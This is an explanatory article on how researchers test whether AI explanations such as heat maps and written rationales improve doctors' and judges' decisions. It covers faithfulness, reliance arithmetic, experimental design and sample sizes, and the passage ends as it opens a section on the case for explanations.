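# Whether AI explanations improve human decisions in medicine and law

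## What it means for an AI explanation to aid a decision

Researchers in explainable AI build methods for showing people why an AI system produced a given output. These methods matter most when a person takes advice from an AI system but is responsible for the final decision, as a doctor is with a suggested diagnosis or a judge with a defendant's risk score. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a doctor who sees the grounds for the advice decides better than one who sees the advice alone, partly because researchers have meant different things by "explanation" and "better".

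In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed one. For each X-ray, they all saw a score between 0 and 100 from an AI system and knew that anything under 90 was a warning. Some also saw a heat map, which coloured the regions of the X-ray that weighed most in the score. The scores were the same for both groups. The AI system's published accuracy figures imply that it caught five of the seven lesions and raised false alarms on three of the 43 clear images, so a radiologist who followed every score would have got five cases wrong.

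The number is the AI's *advice*, meaning its recommendation without reasons. The heat map is the *explanation*, meaning anything that comes with the advice and is offered as an account of why the AI gave it. Commercial products often deliver the two together, which makes it easy to credit one with the effects of the other. If a hospital installs a system with heat maps and its radiologists start missing fewer lesions, the number alone may have caused the improvement. Measuring what the heat map added requires comparing these radiologists with others who saw the same number but no heat map (the *advice-only arm* of an experiment).

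### Kinds of explanation

A heat map is one form of *feature attribution*, which shows the parts of the input that most affected the model's output. Another is a bar chart, which might show a judge how much a defendant's age and prior arrests each added to a risk score. An *example-based explanation* shows similar past cases with known labels. For instance, a dermatologist who reads "melanoma" on the screen also sees four earlier photographs of moles that biopsies confirmed as melanoma. A *counterfactual explanation* states what change to the case would change the advice, for instance that the defendant would have been rated low risk with one prior arrest instead of three. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, treats these as the three most common types in decision support.

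Feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar past cases also come close to what courts already ask of human decision-makers. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) found that American law varies in when it requires an explanation but is fairly consistent about what the explanation must contain. It should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the outcome, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently. Feature attributions address the first question and counterfactuals the second. Similar past cases give a reader a starting point for the third.

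Language models have added the *written rationale*, which gives reasons in ordinary language and looks much more like a colleague's explanation than earlier kinds do. For example, a model might answer that a non-compete clause is unenforceable, then give a paragraph of argument for the lawyer to read. Step-by-step reasoning, usually called chain-of-thought, is also a written rationale. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that people can follow such free text more easily than highlighted words because it isn't limited to the wording of the input.

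An *introspective explanation* is a model's report of the factors that actually drove its output. Suppose a model recommends against bail and reports that the defendant's postcode influenced the recommendation more than anything else in the file. That doesn't justify refusing bail, and it may well lead a judge to discard the recommendation. A written rationale for the same recommendation could cite two missed court dates and never mention the postcode. The two kinds of explanation can look identical in writing, and whether models can accurately report what drove their output is a separate empirical question.

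### Faithful, plausible and useful

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately describes the process that produced the advice, and *plausible* if it convinces the reader, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for conflating the two. They gave the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation she believes reflects the model's actual reasoning. They thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case, because legal consequences depend on it. They also expected no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since explaining a model means simplifying it and losing some information, so they proposed asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for its intended use.

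*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible explanation as one that makes the model's prediction convincing, whether or not the prediction is correct. A highly plausible explanation of a wrong diagnosis therefore makes a convincing case for that diagnosis. This risk is greater for written rationales than for most other explanations because, according to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), the way developers train language models makes the models' explanations of their own outputs plausible by default.

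An explanation is *useful* if the person decides better with it than without it. A faithful explanation isn't necessarily useful. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study in which clinicians worked with deliberately biased models, and the explanations showed the irrelevant cues behind the advice, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians' performance dropped with the biased advice, and the explanations did not bring it back up.

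An explanation can also improve decisions without reflecting how the system reached its answer, so better decisions do not prove that an explanation was faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an extreme, hypothetical system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer, but a user would still make better decisions with them because she would believe the answers with highlighted words and doubt those with highlighted punctuation.

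Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation only by how much it improves decisions. They also prove that a perfectly rational reader would gain nothing from an explanation. For example, a program computes a heat map from an X-ray and the model's output, so someone who already had both, and knew exactly how such images relate to disease, would learn nothing further from the heat map. Real radiologists fall short of that ideal, so a heat map could still help them, but only by getting them to use information that was already in front of them.

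### What counts as a better decision

Accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right, is the usual measure, but it can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. In the X-ray experiment, a radiologist who answered "no lesion" for all 50 images would have scored 86%. Senoner and colleagues therefore use *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share right among images with a lesion and the share right among images without one. Some errors are also worse than others. Guo and colleagues model a physician's choice about a biopsy in which operating on a sick patient has a value of 1, operating on a healthy one has a value of 0, and leaving the patient alone has a value in between. She should operate when she thinks the probability of disease is above that middle value, which could be 50% for one physician and 90% for another. An explanation could therefore improve decisions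 for one of them and not the other.

*Appropriate reliance* means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is *overreliance*, and rejecting it when it is right is *underreliance*. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) searched the literature since 2018 and found 22 experiments, among 729 search results, that measured appropriate reliance objectively. They prefer a stricter definition, which requires the person to be able to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Without that requirement, someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system would appear to rely on it appropriately.

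Confidence should also match accuracy. About nine in ten of the findings that a radiologist calls 90% certain should be correct, because a colleague who reads "almost certainly benign" will act on that level of certainty. An explanation that made the radiologist more confident in every finding without changing her accuracy would do harm that doesn't show up in a count of correct answers.

Explanations also take time, both to give and to read. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that a doctor who explained every diagnosis to another doctor might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment had 35 minutes for 50 images, or 42 seconds each, and Senoner and colleagues tracked how fast they decided.

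Fairness can change independently of all of these. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) revisit an earlier experiment of Schoeffer's in which people overrode more of the AI's recommendations when the explanation highlighted gendered features and fewer when it highlighted only task-relevant ones. The participants got no better at choosing which recommendations to override. Changing how often people override the AI can thus make outcomes fairer or less fair without improving their judgment of individual cases.

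The most demanding standard is *complementary performance*, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone. This is possible in medicine. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared physicians with an AI model on chest X-rays for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The model was more accurate on the easier images and the physicians on the difficult ones. When the model read each image first and passed the uncertain ones to a physician, the two together did better than either alone. An explanation that falls short of this standard can still be worth having if the law or the hospital requires a human to decide and the explanation improves that decision.

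Reported trust and satisfaction are not on this list, although researchers often measure them. *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, for instance, reports two experiments on how different explanations affect people's attitudes to a simulated diagnostic system. In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, four of the seven medical imaging studies linked explanations to higher perceived trust. Such findings are useful to anyone who wants clinicians to adopt a system. But trust is an attitude to the system as a whole, and a good decision requires treating its right and wrong outputs differently. As Schoeffer and colleagues observe, trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since a doctor short of time may follow a system she distrusts. A rise in trust would be welcome if it came from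 the cases where the AI was right, but a questionnaire can't show whether it did.

### The arithmetic of following advice

Schoeffer and colleagues start from the fact that, in a yes-or-no decision, there are only two ways to end up right: to follow correct advice or to override wrong advice. If *p* is the AI's accuracy, then

final accuracy = *p* × (share right when the AI is right) + (1 − *p*) × (share right when the AI is wrong).

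In an example with invented numbers, an AI system is right in 80% of cases (*p* = 0.8). Physicians judge 1,000 cases with its advice alone and another 1,000 with its advice and an explanation.

| Invented cases | Right with advice alone | Right with advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 800 where the AI is right | 720 (90%) | 768 (96%) |
| 200 where the AI is wrong | 80 (40%) | 30 (15%) |
| All 1,000 | 800 (80.0%) | 798 (79.8%) |

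With the explanation, the physicians agree with the AI in 93.8% of cases, up from 84%, and they would probably say that they trust it more. But their accuracy falls by two cases in a thousand. In every thousand cases, they get 48 more right by following correct advice, but they also accept 50 AI errors that they used to catch. They are no more accurate than the AI alone, which would have scored 80%.

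An explanation that makes people agree more raises accuracy only if

*p* × (gain when the AI is right) > (1 − *p*) × (loss when the AI is wrong).

At *p* = 0.8, each point gained on right advice offsets four points lost on wrong advice. The six-point gain in the example could have offset a loss of 24 points, but the loss was 25. The break-even AI accuracy for this change in behaviour is 25/31, or about 80.6%. The same change would have raised final accuracy by almost 4.5 points with an AI system that was right 95% of the time, and lowered it by 6.4 points with one that was right 60% of the time. So an explanation that only persuades people to follow the AI will look helpful with an accurate model and harmful with an inaccurate one. An experiment that includes more AI errors than a hospital would meet in practice can therefore make an explanation look harmful when it would improve accuracy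 in that hospital.

Two explanations can lead to the same accuracy while having opposite effects on how often people follow the AI. In a hypothetical case from Schoeffer and colleagues, the AI is right 70% of the time, and people who cannot tell its good advice from its bad score 50%. One intervention makes them follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct, so they catch every AI error but also reject much of the good advice. Another makes them follow 90% of the advice, and they catch no errors. Both groups score 60%. The second intervention would be a poor choice for a hospital that wants its physicians to catch the AI's errors, but this would not be visible in the overall score.

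In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But there was no evidence that they helped participants tell correct advice from incorrect. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

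Defenders of explanations expect them to help people decide correctly more often when the AI is wrong, because a doctor who sees the grounds for a diagnosis can check them. Sceptics expect explanations to persuade more than they inform, so that people agree with the AI more often and miss more of its errors. A third group would rather improve the model or change the order of work, for example by having the doctor commit to a judgement before she sees the AI's. The three groups disagree about whether adding explanations to the AI's advice makes decisions more accurate, whether the effect depends on the reader's expertise, whether the medical findings apply to judges and lawyers, and whether explanations would help more if they showed how the model actually reached its answer.

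## How an experiment isolates the effect of an explanation

A fair comparison with a group that sees only the AI's advice is difficult because an explanation normally comes with advice, takes time to read, and can change how someone handles later cases. Suppose a hospital's radiologists already use an AI score to look for lung lesions, and the hospital wants to know whether adding heat maps would help them.

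### Which groups to compare

The hospital could divide its radiologists into three groups. One works alone, one sees only the score, and one sees both the score and the heat map.

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, used these three groups. They recruited 300 people online to predict either whether a defendant would reoffend or whether someone had a high income. On the income task, people given advice alone and people given advice with an explanation were both clearly more accurate than people with no AI. The difference between the two AI groups could easily have been chance. Without the advice-only group, the explanation would have looked like the cause of the improvement.

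A fourth group sees the advice with an empty explanation, which has the same length and appearance as a real one but no useful content. Such explanations may still influence people. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes an experiment in which people were more willing to grant a request that came with a reason, even when the reason conveyed nothing. The same seems to happen with AI. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes a study in which meaningless numbers offered as an explanation led both AI experts and non-experts to trust a system too much. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarizes another study, in which empty explanations made people agree with an AI classifier much more often than no explanation did.

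With four groups, the hospital can make these comparisons:

| Groups compared | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Advice only and no AI | The effect of the advice |
| Advice with explanation and advice only | The full effect of adding the explanation |
| Advice with empty explanation and advice only | The effect of having something extra to look at |
| Advice with explanation and advice with empty explanation | The effect of what the explanation contains |

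Comparing the heat maps with advice alone is enough to decide whether to buy them. Comparing them with an empty explanation, such as random highlighting, helps to show why they worked. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Heat maps that highlighted the words that influenced the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but heat maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlapped. Most of the benefit may therefore have had little to do with which words the model used.

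Empty explanations are hard to write. One option is to restate the advice at length ("the system's analysis of the image indicates a lesion"), but an attentive doctor will notice the padding. Another is to borrow the explanation from a different case, which gets the tone right but may contradict the case in front of her and put her on guard. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) included an empty-explanation condition in experiments on forecasts of household electricity use. It found that adding text raised confidence whatever the text contained, and that real explanations did not raise accuracy on any of five tasks. But two language models stood in for human readers, so the result is at best a prediction about how people would respond.

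Including a group that receives empty explanations can also show that content matters. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people who received explanations they could act on scored higher on puzzles than people who received empty ones. The two groups were about equally satisfied, so a satisfaction survey alone would not have revealed the difference in scores.

### Keeping the advice the same

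The comparison fails if the groups receive different advice. This is rarely a problem with heat maps, since a program usually computes them after the score. It is a serious problem with language models, because prompting a model to explain its reasoning can change its answer. *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* reports that GPT-4 could imitate clinicians' reasoning without losing diagnostic accuracy. But similar accuracy doesn't guarantee the same advice, since the answers from two prompts can each be right 70% of the time and be wrong about different patients.

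The safest method is to run the model once, save its answer and its reasons, and show the advice-only group just the answer. Both groups then see the same answer, which the model reached by reasoning. Researchers could instead ask the model to justify a saved answer, but this would test a defence written after the fact. For introspective explanations, they would also have to check that the model's report of its reasons was true.

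One experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) kept the AI's accuracy the same across groups, but not its answers. A hundred people solved abstract visual puzzles, some with no AI and the rest with one of four kinds of AI support. The group with written rationales saw answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, the group with heat maps saw answers from a specialized neural network, and the advice-only group saw a mixture. Each AI group saw six right answers and four wrong ones, but the language model's mistakes may have been easier or harder to spot than the network's. A difference between the written rationales and the heat maps could therefore have come from the mistakes instead of the explanations. For its main findings, a radiology trial of rationale formats, *The effect of medical explanations from large language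 models on diagnostic accuracy*, compares physicians who all had a language model's support, so the differences between them at least can't come from having that support.

An explanation can also give its readers information that the advice-only group doesn't get, such as the fact that the model is usually off by 20%. Lukassen and colleagues controlled for this by giving the comparison group the same performance figures and feature attributions, so that the prose was the only difference.

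### Right advice and wrong advice

An explanation can help people follow good advice but make them worse at rejecting bad advice, and the two effects can cancel out. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and concluded that explanations can increase clinicians' trust but may also lead them to trust incorrect recommendations. Researchers therefore need to report results separately for right and wrong advice, and to show participants enough wrong advice to make that possible. If an AI system is right 95% of the time, a participant who reads 20 cases will see one error on average.

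Researchers get around this with *seeded errors*, which are pieces of wrong advice included on purpose. They can alter the AI's output or pick cases that the AI got wrong. Picking real errors is better when there are enough of them, because an invented error may be less plausible than anything the system would produce, and nobody knows how the system would have explained it. Cohen and colleagues picked real errors. On the visual puzzles, people with written rationales chose the AI's answer 84.2% of the time when it was right, and found the correct answer 16.2% of the time when the AI was wrong. For people who instead saw the AI's probability for each option, the rates were 75.8% and 37.5%, although with 20 people per group these differences were not statistically significant.

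A useful explanation should raise the share of the AI's right answers that people accept, the share of its wrong answers that they correct, or both, without lowering either. Both rose in the same researchers' experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. With written rationales, people accepted 89.2% of right answers, up from 62.5% with advice alone, and corrected 47.5% of wrong ones, up from 27.5%.

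Separate figures for correct and incorrect AI advice let a hospital recalculate the overall effect for its own system, which may make far fewer errors than the one in the experiment. The recalculation is only approximate, because people also adjust to how often the AI fails. Someone who has just seen it get four cases out of ten wrong will treat the next heat map differently from someone who hasn't seen it fail all month. This adjustment also depends on feedback. Alufaisan and colleagues told participants after every decision whether they had been right, so participants could learn how good the AI was, whereas a radiologist may wait months for a biopsy result or never hear of one.

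### When people see the advice

Participants can decide before seeing the AI's advice, or they can see it from the start. Deciding first gives the researcher a record of what each person thought without help. Cohen and colleagues asked 27 people to answer each puzzle before any help, again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

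This design needs few people, but everyone saw the explanation only after settling on a response to the advice, so the explanation could not influence that response. The final stage also gave people another chance to think. A comparison group given that chance without an explanation would have shown the effect of the extra thinking alone. Writing down a first answer may also make people defend it. In this experiment, each extra point of initial confidence reduced the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%.

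If participants see the case, the AI's advice and the explanation all at once, the researcher can't tell whether a radiologist who agreed with the AI was persuaded by it or would have reached the same conclusion anyway. A reasonable design is to have everyone decide alone first, then randomly assign them to see either the advice alone or the advice with the explanation. But if a hospital's software will show everything at once, the experiment should also include groups that see it that way, because a result from one setup may not hold in the other.

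### Whether each person sees both versions

In a *between-subject* design, each person stays in one group throughout. Nothing can carry over from one condition to the other, but radiologists differ a lot in skill, so researchers need many of them to make the groups comparable. In a *within-subject* design, each person works under both conditions and is compared with herself. One such design is the *crossover*, in which half of the radiologists start with heat maps and then work without them, while the others do the reverse. Researchers can also *interleave* the conditions by deciding at random, case by case, whether to show the heat map.

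Learning and carry-over can distort the results of any within-subject design. If a radiologist reads the same X-rays twice, she may remember them, so researchers either leave a gap of several weeks or use fresh images. Even with fresh images, she may have noticed after 25 heat maps that the AI makes mistakes on X-rays that show pacemakers, and she will still know this when the heat maps disappear. Her results without heat maps are then better than if she had never seen one, which makes the heat maps look less useful. A crossover design balances the order, so researchers can detect this problem by comparing people who started with heat maps to people who started without. An interleaved design mixes cases with and without heat maps from the start, so it doesn't allow this comparison.

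Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found 274 trials that compared decisions with and without an algorithm's help, from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Of these, 124 kept each person in one condition, 65 were crossovers, and 46 interleaved the conditions. The counts are approximate because an AI tool searched for and screened the papers, and the one human reviewer had to correct its description of the trial design 95 times.

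Carry-over can also occur because the AI is available in only some cases. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a single judge saw defendants' risk scores only in even-numbered cases. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that a judge who wants to treat defendants consistently might ignore a score that she sees in only half of her cases. In one of their models, a judge follows the score only once the share of cases with a score passes a threshold. If the threshold were 60%, a trial that showed the score in half the cases would find almost no effect, but showing it in every case afterward would have a large effect.

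In theory, the design can change how far people follow advice in two other ways. A judge may respond less to "high risk" warnings the more of them she sees, and the number she sees depends on where the researchers set the cut-off. She may also respond less after seeing the AI make mistakes, which depend on the model they chose. These effects come from mathematical models of how a judge might behave, which don't show that the Wisconsin judge behaved this way. The researchers who ran the Wisconsin trial tested whether one case affected the next and found no effect, but they acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect one.

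### How many people and how many cases

Suppose the hospital thinks that heat maps would raise accuracy from 75% to 80%, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level. A standard formula gives the number of independent decisions it needs in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090.

Twenty decisions by one radiologist are not independent, because a good radiologist tends to be right on all of them more often than a poor one. The *intraclass correlation* measures this. It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between people. If it is 0.05 and each radiologist reads 20 cases, the number of decisions has to grow by a factor called the *design effect*:

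1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95.

The hospital therefore needs about 2,130 decisions per group, or about 106 radiologists reading 20 cases each. This illustrative calculation uses assumed inputs, not data from a published trial. With an intraclass correlation of 0.15, each group would need about 210 radiologists. At a correlation of 0.05, giving each radiologist 100 cases would reduce the requirement to about 65 radiologists, but no number of cases would bring it below 55.

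Few trials are this large. In Wang and Baiocchi's review, the median trial had 89 people, and the median number of decisions per person was 28. If researchers split 89 people into two groups and the correlation was 0.05, the smallest difference they could reliably detect would be about seven points. A crossover could detect a smaller difference because it compares each person with themselves.

Measuring how often radiologists catch AI errors requires even more participants. If the AI is wrong in four of the 20 cases, the trial with 106 radiologists per group yields only 424 decisions per group in which the advice is wrong. It could detect a change of about ten percentage points in how often radiologists catch the errors, but would probably miss a change of five. A trial large enough to measure overall accuracy can therefore be far too small to show whether the explanation causes overreliance.

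The cases are a sample as well. If all 212 radiologists read the same 20 X-rays, the hospital learns a lot about those 20 X-rays, but what it wants to know about is the ones that will arrive next year. A heat map may be very helpful on one image and misleading on another. Roughly, the uncertainty in the measured effect has three parts:

variance = (variation between readers / number of readers) + (variation between cases / number of cases) + (remaining noise / number of decisions).

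"Variation" here means how much the *effect of the heat map* differs between readers or cases. Adding readers does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from differences between cases. If the effect typically varied by 15 points from image to image, a study with 20 images would have a standard error of at least 3.4 points however many radiologists took part, which is too large to establish a five-point improvement. The calculation of 106 radiologists therefore assumes that each reads her own 20 cases from a large pool.

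*Multi-reader multi-case* analysis, as radiology researchers call it, accounts for the sampling of both readers and cases. A *mixed model* also does this, by estimating how much of the variation comes from each. An analysis that treats every decision as independent will produce margins of error that are too narrow and find effects that would not appear with other radiologists and X-rays.

### What a bundled trial cannot show

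Some of the best-known trials compare AI as a whole with no AI. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians in late 2023 to work with or without GPT-4, which they used through the ChatGPT website. Both groups could use their normal resources, such as Google and medical reference sites. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses and the reasoning.

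The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The estimated difference between physicians with and without GPT-4 was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, so the trial did not show that the physicians would do equally well with or without GPT-4.

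The trial tested whether giving doctors a chatbot and no training would improve their diagnoses. It can't isolate the effect of explanations, because a chatbot gives physicians diagnoses and reasons in the same reply, and no group received the diagnoses alone. The advice also varied, since physicians wrote their own questions and the researchers deliberately did not tell them how to use the chatbot. Some physicians may never have seen the diagnosis that GPT-4 reached on its own. Others may have seen it and dismissed it, and the trial can't show whether better reasons would have changed their minds. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the researchers proposed several reasons for the gap, such as poor prompting and attachment to a first impression, but tested none of them.

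A positive result would have been just as hard to interpret. In a sister trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered questions about managing patients, and those with GPT-4 scored higher. That improvement could have come entirely from the model's recommendations or entirely from its reasons. *From Tool to Teammate* followed up on the diagnostic trial with a customized version of GPT-4 in set workflows, which gave the researchers more control over how physicians and AI worked together.

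To isolate the effect of the explanations, researchers could run GPT-4 once on each case and save its list of diagnoses and its reasons. They would then show some physicians only the list, others the list with the reasons, and others the list with an empty rationale. The physicians couldn't ask follow-up questions, as they ordinarily can with a chatbot, but the comparison would show what the reasons added.

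### How much there was to gain

A finding that heat maps added one percentage point could mean that radiologists made poor use of them. It could also mean that there was only one point to gain. Guo and colleagues propose calculating the possible gain before running the experiment. Their method takes a set of cases with known answers and works out two averages:

- *R*₀ is the best result that someone could achieve by knowing only how common the disease is and making the same choice for everyone.
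- *R*ₓ is the result of an ideal user, who extracts everything that the X-ray and the rest of the file reveal about the disease.

The difference, *R*ₓ − *R*₀, is the ceiling. Real radiologists fall short of it, and an explanation might bring them closer. If the ceiling is very low, the researchers should choose a different task, because no explanation could help much.

Next, they have some people make the decisions without explanations and calculate how well an ideal user could do from those decisions alone. If that is already close to *R*ₓ, the people are using nearly all of the available information and an explanation could add little. The researchers run the randomized experiment only after this step, then measure the actual gain over the advice-only arm and compare it with the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 12 points, radiologists without heat maps capture 7 of them, and heat maps add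 1. The heat maps have captured only 1 of the remaining 5 points, so better ones might be worth designing.

In a worked example, Guo and colleagues used hospital records and chest X-rays to model the decision whether to do a biopsy, on a scale where operating on a sick patient is worth 1. The ceiling was about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of the baseline. They also asked how much an ideal user could learn from an explanation alone, without the X-ray. Similar past cases were more informative than feature attributions, but both fell well short of the ceiling, so a doctor would still need to study the X-ray. The researchers derived the human decisions by applying a rule to written radiology reports, so the example demonstrates the method but doesn't show how doctors behave.

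The method also helps explain old results. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were positive, the effects of explanations ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. People's own decisions already reflected almost all the information in the explanations. Researchers could have predicted this from a small pilot without explanations. People who judged whether hotel reviews were fake did much worse on their own, which left more room for help.

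The ceiling is an estimate that depends on how the researchers group similar X-rays. They have to group them because X-rays contain so much detail that a naive calculation would find a perfect pattern in any finite set. The true ceiling is higher if a doctor also knows things that aren't in the file, such as how ill the patient looks.

### Effects that change with use

A radiologist's first heat map may fascinate her and her thousandth may not. She might learn when to distrust the AI, or she might stop checking it. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of the 274 trials looked at how effects change with repeated use or persist after the help stops, although every trial included at least one person who got help more than once. They propose measuring four effects. They define these for AI assistance as a whole, but the same comparisons work for explanations if everyone sees the AI's score throughout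 and only the heat map comes and goes. In the tenth week of a trial, for example:

| Effect | Radiologists compared in week 10 |
|---|---|
| Global | Those who have had heat maps since the start and those who have never had them |
| Immediate | Those who get heat maps for the first time this week and those who have never had them |
| Habituation | Those who have had heat maps since the start and those who get them for the first time this week |
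| Skilling | Those who had heat maps until this week and have just lost them, and those who have never had them |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and the habituation effect. If heat maps raised accuracy by 4 points on first use but habituation lowered it by 6, they would lower accuracy by 2 points in week 10. A hospital that ran only a one-day experiment would see the 4-point gain and have reason to adopt them. If heat maps instead hurt at first and helped later, the hospital could have its radiologists practise with them on old images before using them on patients. A negative skilling effect would mean that radiologists had come to depend on the heat maps and now read images less accurately without them than if they had never used them.

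To measure all four, Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* trial. Some people have the help throughout, some never have it, and the rest gain or lose it at randomly assigned times, so every later period includes people who have just started and people who have just stopped. Hospitals already use *stepped wedge* trials, in which groups start a treatment at different times, and the "double" refers to the groups that stop.

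Interleaved trials can go badly wrong when behaviour changes with use. Wang and Baiocchi derive the size of the error for three simple models of behaviour. Suppose that an AI is right 80% of the time, that the trial shows its advice in half of the cases, and that constant use would eventually make people 20 points more likely to agree with it, whether it is right or wrong. In their model, a long interleaved trial would underestimate the benefit of the AI by

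(1 − 0.5) × (2 × 0.8 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.06, or 6 points.

In this model, the extra agreement raises accuracy because the AI is usually right, and people who see its advice only half the time never fully develop the habit of agreeing. If people who always saw the advice instead learned to agree 20 points more with right advice and 20 points less with wrong advice, the trial would underestimate the benefit by 10 points.

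The drawback of the stepped double wedge is that it needs many participants. In simulations of growing agreement, it needed at least 175 to estimate the overall effect more accurately than an interleaved trial when behaviour changed as much as in this example, and at least 833 when it changed half as much. The median trial had 89. A smaller trial can keep people in one group for several weeks and compare early results with late ones. This would show whether the effect changed over time, but not whether the explanations or something else in those weeks caused the change.

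### Answers, incentives and real practice

All of these designs need a correct answer for each case. A biopsy can supply one for a suspected tumour. For many diagnoses, researchers rely on a panel of experts, who should judge the cases without seeing the AI's advice, since otherwise agreement with the AI would count as accuracy. Experts also disagree with each other, so in the trial by Goh and colleagues, two of the three graders independently scored each case and met to discuss it when their scores differed by more than 10%. In law, the correct answer can be unavailable, because a court that detains a defendant never learns what he would have done if released.

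The task should be the real decision. Some researchers instead ask people to predict the AI's output, which is easier to score because that output is always known. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) warns against relying on such proxy tasks. An explanation could help people predict the AI's output without helping them notice when it is wrong.

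Participants also need a reason to try. Alufaisan and colleagues paid each participant $4, and Goh and colleagues offered physicians $100 or up to $200 for completing the study. Participants on a flat fee can save time by skipping the explanations, which may then appear to have no effect. Cohen and colleagues instead tied pay in their three-stage puzzle experiment to the number of right answers. In medicine, paying for each right answer treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, but researchers can set a larger penalty for the worse mistake. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviews how such studies pay participants and calls for a standardized but flexible approach to designing and reporting incentives.

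Many experiments use members of the public because doctors are expensive and busy. The doctors who do volunteer may not be typical. Goh and colleagues recruited through email lists at three academic medical centres, and almost half of their participants were still in training. Volunteers may also be more curious about AI than their colleagues.

Researchers should publish their plan before they collect data, including the main outcome, the sample size and the analysis. An experiment on explanations can measure accuracy, agreement, speed, confidence and trust, separately for experts and novices and for right and wrong advice. Even if explanations had no effect, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of ten independent comparisons was statistically significant at the 5% level. Goh and colleagues fixed their sample size in advance, named one primary outcome and treated the others as exploratory.

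Most of this research takes place outside real practice. Wang and Baiocchi classed 206 of their 274 trials as laboratory or vignette studies. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, other clinicians had already interviewed the patients, chosen the relevant facts and written them up. Choosing those facts is a large part of diagnosis. Participants in a vignette study also know that it is a test and that no patient will suffer if they are wrong. Field trials avoid these problems, but no hospital could deliberately give its doctors wrong advice about real patients. Researchers studying how explanations affect responses to AI errors must therefore wait for errors to happen or use vignettes.

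## The case that explanations let people check AI advice

Suppose a radiologist thinks an X-ray is clear, but an AI gives it a high score for a lesion. With only the score, she can accept it, ignore it, or search the whole image again. A heat map shows her which region to search. If she finds only a blood vessel there, she can dismiss the warning, and if she finds a nodule she had missed, she can accept it. People who favour explanations think an expert can often judge a reason even when she couldn't have reached the answer herself. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) describes the worry behind this view, which is that a clinician who can't follow an AI's reasoning has no rational way to resolve a disagreement with it.

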